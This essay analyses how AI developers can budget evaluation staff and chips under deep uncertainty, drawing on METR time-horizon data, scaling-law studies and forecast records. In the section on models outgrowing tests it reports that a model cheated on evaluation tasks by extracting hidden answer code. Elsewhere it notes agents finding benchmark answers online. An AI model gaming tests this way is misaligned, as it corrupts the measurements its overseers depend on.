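# Planning AI evaluation and compute budgets under deep uncertainty

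## The planning problem and what makes it deeply uncertain

A company that develops AI models must set two budgets before it knows what its next models will be able to do. The first is this year's evaluation budget, which is the money, staff, computing capacity and calendar time set aside for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). The second is next year's compute budget, which is the computing capacity for training, running and testing models. Both depend on how capable the next models will be. A model that can work unaided for a week needs different tests, different testers and far more machine time than one that fails after an hour, and the company must hire the testers and order the machines well before it can observe which kind of model it will have.

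The evaluation budget pays for test tasks and the people who write them, specialists who attempt the same tasks to provide a human baseline, and the chips that run the model during tests. The compute budget pays for training runs, the many smaller experiments that precede them, and the capacity to answer customers' requests. Both budgets cover chips, and a chip running a test cannot train a successor or serve a customer at the same time. An evaluation team therefore needs access to chips as well as money. The conflict is probably worst just before a release, when evaluators need the finished model for long runs and everyone else wants it too.

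The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the Act classes as carrying systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). Providers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. For those that sign, the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code (European Commission, 2025). Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU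 AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Measure 8.2 of the Code requires providers to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists computational resources among these, along with staff, money and access to information. The word "appropriate" does not specify an amount, so a signatory has to work out how many chips it needs for models it has not yet built.

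### One developer, two growth rates

In this invented example, a developer owns 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations for AI models, and reserves 100 of them for evaluations. It is January, and new chips arrive twelve months after the company orders them. The delay between deciding to obtain something and being able to use it is called the *lead time*.

The finance department asks how many evaluation chips the company will need next year. If the evaluation team answers with a single number, it has given a *point estimate*. A *range* gives a lower and an upper value, with or without a stated probability that the true number lies between them. A *scenario* is one completely specified future, including the pace of model improvement, the price of chips and the tests that regulators expect, against which the company can try out a plan. If the company signs a contract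 for 1,000 more chips and has to pay for them whether or not it needs them, it has made a *commitment*. It can instead pay a smaller fee now for an *option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to obtain the chips later.

Suppose the need for evaluation chips grows at the same rate as the models' capabilities. This is a simplification, since a longer task does not always take proportionally more computing. Some staff expect the need to double every 7 months, and others expect it to double every 4. Both figures are within the range researchers have measured for some AI capabilities. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

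| Months after the January decision | Growth if the need doubles every 7 months | Growth if the need doubles every 4 months | Faster growth divided by slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 12 (the chips arrive) | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 (end of the chips' first year in use) | 10.8-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |

The order has to be right for the whole of next year, so it depends on how many evaluation chips the hypothetical developer will need by month 24. It will need about 1,080 if the doubling time is 7 months, and 6,400 if it is 4 months, which is nearly two thirds of all the chips it now owns. The staff's disagreement about the doubling time hasn't changed, but the ratio between the two purchases it implies doubles with every 9.3 months that the plan has to look ahead. A supplier who could deliver nine months sooner would therefore nearly halve that ratio, even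 if the company learned nothing new about AI.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Which planning method makes sense depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used *risk* for measurable uncertainty, where the decision-maker knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used *uncertainty* (now usually "Knightian uncertainty") for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. Knight attributed the difficulty in business to the time production takes, because a producer has to estimate at the outset both what its operations will yield and what customers will want when they are finished. Similarly, an AI developer does not know what a training run will produce or how heavily people will use the result.

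Knight made a concession that weakens his own distinction. He wrote that people facing an isolated case turn their opinion into something like odds, and act the same way whether or not statistics support those odds. The distinction still matters to a planner because few decisions are isolated. When decisions recur, errors partly cancel, so a company that renews small contracts every month can tolerate being wrong about any one of them. Knight allowed an exception for the decision on which a person's whole fortune depends. A developer that ties up most of its capital in chips for several years is close to that position, and has no other bets of this kind over which to average the mistake.

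*Deep uncertainty* is a broader notion. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, apply the term when analysts do not know, or the people deciding cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- the conceptual model of how the driving forces are related;
- the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model;
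- the value to place on the different outcomes.

All three occur at the invented developer. One engineer believes that capability depends on the amount of compute used in training, while another believes it comes increasingly from techniques applied afterwards, so they would buy different things. The disagreement over 7 months versus 4 is about probabilities. Even with a perfect forecast, the head of security and the head of sales would disagree about how many weeks of delay to accept to catch a dangerous ability that a shorter test would miss, and no amount of data about models would settle that disagreement.

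A two-year budget can be deeply uncertain, even though Lempert and colleagues were writing about policy over decades. Their definition depends on whether there is an agreed model with agreed probabilities, not on how long the plan runs, and a group that cannot say whether its needs will grow 11-fold or 64-fold does not have such a model. A more cautious reading would be that only parts of the budget are deeply uncertain. That seems right to me for most companies, but it needs working out item by item.

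The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a narrower idea of deep uncertainty. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) treats Knightian and deep uncertainty as a single category, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are imprecise. The report recommends giving a range of plausible values so that decision-makers can apply their own views on precaution. The IPCC also warned that a set of scenarios cannot objectively yield a probability distribution, so having five scenarios does not mean that each has a 20 per cent chance.

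Policy analysts often grade uncertainty on a scale between complete certainty and total ignorance. A common version has four levels. At level 1, the future is clear enough that a planner only checks whether small changes in the inputs matter. At level 2, the planner has usable probabilities. At level 3, the planner has a handful of plausible futures but no probabilities for them. Level 4 covers two quite different situations. Either there are a great many plausible futures that the planner can still bound, or the planner knows only that something is missing from the list.

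### Three items in the same budget

Next month's token price is near the low end of the uncertainty scale. Model providers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and an evaluation team pays these charges whenever it uses another company's model, for instance to grade answers. Today's price is public, and old price lists show how often and by how much providers change it, so a planner can form the group of similar cases that Knight had in mind. A new model may still bring a sudden jump, but a point estimate with a modest margin is enough for most months, and anything more elaborate would be wasted effort.

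A model's score on a particular test in a year's time is harder to predict. The possible outcomes are all known, since the score must fall between 0 and 100 per cent, and earlier models supply a trend. But the planner has to choose a curve to extend that trend, and curves that fit past scores equally well can diverge widely over the following year. The model also does not exist yet, and its makers may not have decided how to train it. This is close to the IPCC's case of known outcomes and imprecise probabilities, at level 3 or the bounded part of level 4. The natural forecast is a range, provided its users remember that any probability attached to it is largely a judgement.

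Planners cannot give even a range for a kind of capability that nobody has yet listed, because they have no quantity to estimate. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains why standard decision theory helps little here. The theory starts with a table whose rows are the available actions, whose columns are the possible states of the world, and whose cells give the consequence of each action in each state. Whoever draws up the table must already have identified every contingency that matters, so an unlisted capability has no column. Rules that need no probabilities, such as choosing the action with the least bad worst case, need the same table. Helgeson mentions proposals for representing a decision-maker's awareness that the columns are incomplete, but a decision-maker who knows that columns are missing still doesn't know what they are.

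The company can nonetheless keep some staff and chips unassigned, and spend part of the year looking for abilities without a target in mind. The Code's provisions on model evaluation include open-ended testing for emerging properties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary. Because no forecast supports this reserve of staff and chips, it is hard to defend within the company when another team wants the same chips and can show exactly what it would do with them.

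### Predict, then act

Most budgets ignore these gradations. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call the usual procedure "predict-then-act", in which analysts use the evidence to form a best estimate of the future and then recommend the best action for that future. They grant that it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial.

Single-number forecasts have advantages that their critics usually understate. Departments can add the numbers together and write them into contracts. A single number also makes somebody accountable. A manager who forecast a need for 1,000 chips and turned out to need 3,000 was clearly wrong, but a forecast of "between 500 and 7,000" is hard to prove wrong and gives the purchasing department almost nothing to work with. When a purchase is small or easy to reverse, a bad forecast does limited damage,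 and a more careful analysis may cost more than it saves.

A disputed prediction is a problem when a large purchase depends on it. According to Lempert and colleagues, participants can end up in gridlock, arguing over projections instead of solutions, or become overconfident and choose a solution that fails once the future turns out differently. Planning for the midpoint does not solve this. If the invented developer assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months, midway between 4 and 7, it plans for 21-fold growth and about 2,060 evaluation chips. That is nearly twice what it needs at the slower pace and less than a third of what it needs at the faster. The 21-fold figure is also below the average of the two outcomes, 37-fold, because compounding makes the faster case much larger.

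A best estimate can also depend heavily on an assumption that its readers don't see. In 2007 the United States Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that compensated insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters, letting that compensation vary from nothing to the full loss. In the model, renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

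RAND developed the rival method, so it had an interest in choosing this example. The example also does not prove that prediction was at fault, since an analyst working towards a best estimate could have picked a more realistic figure than zero, or varied the figure and noticed the effect. But the procedure did not require analysts to check the figure. An evaluation budget can contain a similar assumption, for instance that next year's model will need the same tests as this year's, only more of them.

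Helgeson adds two objections from planning for climate change, where analysts commonly forecast the regional climate first and then consider what to build. First, the forecasts are slow and expensive, and the modellers' choices may make them most accurate about variables that turn out not to matter for the decision. A developer could likewise pay for an excellent forecast of test scores when its budget depends mainly on how long each test takes to run. Second, if planners devise their plans to suit the likeliest futures and the forecast is overconfident, they will compare too narrow a set of plans. The invented developer might choose carefully between 1,000 and 1,200 extra chips without pricing an option on 5,000. How much this matters in practice depends on how wrong forecasts of AI capability tend to be.

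## How far capability forecasts have missed

How far a forecast of AI capability misses depends on the measure being forecast. Since 2024, broad averages over many tests have risen steadily enough that simply extending the trend came close to the actual scores a year later. Scores on single tests have been far less regular, and some have gone from almost nothing to most of the available points within months. Evaluation teams have to prepare particular tests, so the steadiness of the averages is of limited help to them.

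### Smooth averages, uneven tasks

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls along a regular curve, called a *scaling law*, as developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can therefore fit the curve on small models and extend it to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. But customers and regulators care about what a model can do, so a planner also needs a way to predict scores on actual tasks from loss.

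Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined that link using results that other teams had already published. Their main data set covers 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. Where the link is well behaved, the score *y* follows

*y* = *a* · exp(*c* · *x*) + *b*

where *x* measures the model's prediction error on a fixed body of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, fitted this form closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

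The choice of text for measuring the error also mattered. Gadre's team had trained some models on the C4 text collection and others on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, both groups followed the same curve when the error was measured on C4 text, but the C4-trained models appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training collection looked better.

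Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear both in Gadre's study and in one by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's study but rose and fell in Gadre's. The two teams had formatted the task differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, Magnusson's results showed no trend, because the models were too similar in loss for one to appear. A developer that checks its forecasts only on very small models could miss a trend in the same way.

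The 39 per cent figure comes from one group of models and a strict criterion, so it is not a general failure rate. Models still improve on tasks where scores jump suddenly, even if nobody can use small models to predict when the jump will happen. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

Part of the irregularity comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will pass about one attempt in three. Giving credit for each step would make the same improvement look gradual. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later literature, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.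 Safety evaluators often can't use per-step scores, though, because a model that fails the last step of a cyberattack has not carried out the attack.

The same review cites a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds closely to capability, even across changes of size and architecture, as long as the data for pretraining (the first, longest stage of training) stay the same. A developer planning two years ahead can hardly promise to keep the same data. It will also train its models further after pretraining, and this later training can matter more. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models over several years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress to later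 training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the older figures. Even so, a forecast based on this loss would have missed most of the progress.

Forecasts based on broad indices have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that pace implied a score of about 166 in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%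 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

However, an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips or testers, and the average doesn't show which areas are progressing. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but the data were too sparse to rule one out.

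Progress inside a single company can also differ from the public trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR's overall judgement was a range of 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. The estimate covers unreleased models from one company, while Epoch's index follows the best public score from any company, so both could be right. If so, a developer forecasting from public data alone would be ignoring some of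 its best evidence.

### One data set, three growth rates

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, usually by timing people, and then run the model on it six times. They fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

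In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, nearly all of them in software, and remeasured 14 models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons depends heavily on which models are included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in 12 months at the new rate | Growth in 24 months at the new rate |
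|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

The choice of years matters because the horizon's growth seems to have sped up around 2024. The fit starting in 2019 averages slow early years with fast recent ones. The fit starting in 2024 drops the slow years but relies on a handful of models, and METR gives no interval for it. Even the fit starting in 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, or between 11-fold and 5-fold growth in a year.

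A planner should give more weight to the recent fit if they think reasoning models permanently changed the pace of progress, and to the longer series if they think those models brought a single burst. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum essay, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Past data can't settle this disagreement about the right model, which is one of the conditions that Lempert and colleagues count as deep uncertainty.

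The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate of progress. With the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

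Later estimates of the doubling time have settled at around four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated 4.2 months from METR's data for models since late 2024, using the horizon at 80 per cent success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shortens this to 4 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, a figure that shows no sign so far of the predicted slowdown.

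The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizon of any particular model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating human completion times as exactly known. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down without changing slope. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which would change the slope. One of the original work's main authors had already warned, in a post for METR (2026), that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

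A factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Two teams could agree on the doubling time and still disagree by that much about the starting point.

### When a model outgrows its tests

Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon only if it fails some tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, its horizon must be longer than the longest tasks, but evaluators can't tell how much longer. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

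AISI reached a similar limit with its cybersecurity tests. Six of its tasks were eight hours or longer, up to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could still calculate a horizon only because it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. Both organisations needed longer tasks, but writing them and timing people on them is expensive.

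In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

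The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference that would take about 18 months of growth at a four-month doubling time. A company that planned its tests around this model would therefore have been more uncertain about current capabilities than most forecasters are about next year's. Scores on other tests reduced the uncertainty, since they led METR to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals. But an evaluation team could not have used those scores to decide whether to prepare tasks that last a day or a month.

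METR has since updated its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week. They did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The new suite can measure longer tasks when a computer can check the work, but forecasts for tasks of this kind may not apply to tasks that depend on judgement, or the reverse.

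### Forecasts set against outcomes

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. AISI does not present its fitted curve as a prediction, but a planner would naturally use it as one. Over a year, the November estimate implies 2.8-fold growth in task length, and the February estimate implies 5.9-fold growth.

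The February estimate had passed a reasonable check. AISI left out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check measures how much the estimate depends on any one past model, so it could not show that the next two models would break the pattern.

Panels of forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of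 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months, in effect the old long-run rate. A 4-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The same experts put even odds on an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, the trend would reach eight hours in 6 to 10 months at doubling times of 4 to 7 months, so their forecast now makes sense only if progress slows sharply.

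Earlier forecasts of a milestone in mathematics had missed by more. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Events with a probability of 8.6 per cent do sometimes happen, so one such case is weak evidence of how well forecasters judge probabilities in general.

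Scores on new tests can rise even faster. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task. A trend line fitted in March could not have usefully forecast the September scores, because all the scores available then were close to zero. The gap between the two September scores also shows how much a result can depend on the software used with the model.

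Forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards AI that surpasses people. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that it had forecast a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75. One of its curves put the 80 per cent time horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year, but the actual figure was only 1.5 hours the following April.

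ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had likewise seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours on the tasks METR was then using. A year later Greenblatt's expectation was too low. He expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. The same post puts that result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. A scenario that had looked too fast in 2025 looked too slow on this measure in 2026.

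Some forecasts were about right. In November 2025 METR measured the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it to be on trend. But the trend had to hold for only a few months, and the interval was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. The trend in Epoch's index is more impressive because it held for a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that all such charts exaggerate AI capability because test tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's internal data support him on the level of capability. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Even the longer tasks are far shorter than a working week. The completion rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent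 for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models.

Naam adds that real-world capability is growing far more slowly than the charts predict, but the evidence for this is less clear. He looks at how the task length that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time changed between June and October. In March, however, those agents had completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long, which implies a doubling time of less than 7 months. Neither calculation is secure, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. An evaluation budget can also depend on performance on either tidy tests or real-world work. Tidy tests need longer tasks as soon as models outgrow the old ones, whether or not the models can yet do a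 researcher's job.

### Months and contracts

These records are good reason for a planner to use trends over short periods. The invented developer's two growth rates, a doubling every 7 months or every 4, produce forecasts that differ by a factor of only 1.25 after three months, which a modest reserve would cover. A 2.3-fold error in measuring a model's present horizon matters more than the difference between the growth rates for about the first 11 months, so the developer may gain more from measuring its current model better than from improving its forecast of the next one.

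The order, however, has to be right for month 24, when the two growth rates differ by a factor of 5.9. METR's fastest fit has the time horizon doubling every 89 days, which is faster than either rate. If the need for chips grew that fast, the developer's 100 evaluation chips would have to become about 30,000, three times as many as it owns for all purposes. A result that large more likely means that the need for chips can't follow the time horizon indefinitely than that the developer should order so many. Even so, the developer can't treat a 4-month doubling time as the fastest possible case just because it was the faster of the two guesses.

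A revised forecast helps only with chips that the developer has not yet ordered. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. If the developer had ordered chips based on the first estimate, it would have planned for 800 evaluation chips at month 24. The second estimate would have called for about 3,400. A contract that ran for three years after delivery would end in month 48, when even the original disagreement between doubling times of 7 and 4 months would produce a 35-fold difference in the number of chips needed.

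## What an evaluation programme costs and how long it takes to build

An evaluation team writes a task once and measures once how long people take to do it, but it pays for machine time, grading and expert attention again with every new model. The one-off work usually takes longest to arrange, so the team has to start it well before there is a model to test.

### What the team pays for

To write a task, a specialist devises a problem, builds the software environment in which the model will work, and finds a way to check the result. A second person then attempts the task to confirm that it can be solved and that the difficult part can't easily be bypassed. METR found that models cannot yet take over this work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that even setting up someone else's benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software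 for the purpose.

Evaluators measure how long a task is by timing people on it. METR's original time-horizon work used more than 800 of these human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR paid for about two attempts for each usable time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that these times are doubtful because METR stopped most people at eight hours and averaged only the successful attempts. The average leaves out someone who would have finished in ten hours, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Letting people continue would reduce the bias but cost more.

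Once the model exists, the team pays for *inference*, the computation a model does when working on a task. The team needs several attempts per task, because a model may solve a problem once and fail the next time. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The team would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of observing a success. However, extra attempts don't make up for having too few tasks.

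*Elicitation* means improving a model's instructions, tools or *scaffold* (the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps) to get the model's best performance. Some of this work carries over to the next model, but a scaffold that suits one model may hold back another. In Kapoor's tests of web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with a different one. The team may also pay for *red-teaming*, in which specialists try to make the model behave dangerously. The specialists' hours depend on how many models and dangers they examine, and hardly at all on the length of the automated tasks.

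Grading costs little when a program can check the answer. Otherwise the team has to pay experts to grade, or pay for a second model and for experts to check its grades. Someone also has to read the records of what the model did. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search these records and found that one scaffold for a customer-service test contained examples from the test itself. They had to discard the results of runs they had already paid for. On three other benchmarks, agents (models that act through tools over many steps) met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The obstacle may not have caused the failure, but the team has to investigate and perhaps run the task again. In eight cases, agents had found the answers online.

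| Cost | When the team pays | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Once per task, until models outgrow or memorise it | Finding specialists; trial runs |
| Human baselines | Once per task | Recruiting skilled people; the length of the task itself |
| Inference and repeated attempts | For every model | Obtaining chips |
| Elicitation | For every model, with some reuse | Access to the finished model |
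| Expert red-teaming | For every model | Booking experts; the model's release date |
| Grading and reading records | For every model | Expert time, where no program can check the answer |
| Reruns | After a fault or cheating | Finding the fault; a second turn on the chips |
| Outside evaluators | For every model they test | Contracts, secure access and the test period |

### The invented developer's bill

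The invented developer has 60 tasks, all the same length for simplicity. It gives each model 8 attempts at every task and tests 6 models a year. Inference costs $10 for each hour a skilled person would need, so an attempt at a 16-hour task costs $160. Three people also attempt each task, at $150 an hour, and the developer pays for these baselines only once. These figures are invented, although METR used about 8 attempts, according to Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons*.

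If *L* is the length of the tasks in human hours, the first year costs:

- inference: 60 × 8 × $10 × 6 × *L* = $28,800 × *L*
- baselines: 60 × 3 × $150 × *L* = $27,000 × *L*
- total: $55,800 × *L*

| Task length | Inference for one model | Inference for six models | Baselines | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,800 | $28,800 | $27,000 | $55,800 |
| 4 hours | $19,200 | $115,200 | $108,000 | $223,200 |
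| 16 hours | $76,800 | $460,800 | $432,000 | $892,800 |
| 40 hours | $192,000 | $1,152,000 | $1,080,000 | $2,232,000 |

The developer pays about $0.9 million when tasks are 16 hours long, the length above which METR called measurements with its January suite unreliable. The bill falls by nearly half if the same tasks are still useful a year later, but if they have become too easy for the models, the team needs new tasks and has to pay for baselines again.

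The baselines could delay the programme more than their price suggests. Making three attempts at 60 tasks that last 16 hours each would take 2,880 hours, more than all of METR's original baselines combined. Six people working 40-hour weeks would need 12 weeks. If only about half their attempts succeeded, as on METR's longer tasks, they might need 24 weeks to complete each task three times.

The formula leaves out the cost of task writing, elicitation, red-teaming, grading, reruns and outside evaluators. Spending twenty hours writing each task, at the same hourly rate, would add $180,000 regardless of the number of models. The total is therefore useful mainly for working out how costs change as tasks get longer.

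### What evaluators have paid

Public benchmarks can be cheap to run, but costs vary widely. Kapoor's team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The average cost of running one model on one benchmark ranged from $13 to more than $450, and the team skipped one combination because it would have cost about $20,000. On one web-browsing test, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their scores differed by only two percentage points.

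*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analysed an enlarged version of this data set and put the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. A single newer test with longer runs can cost more than that. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software test, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. A team improving an agent runs such a test after every change to the instructions, scaffold or model, so its yearly bill depends as much on how often it tests as on the price of each pass.

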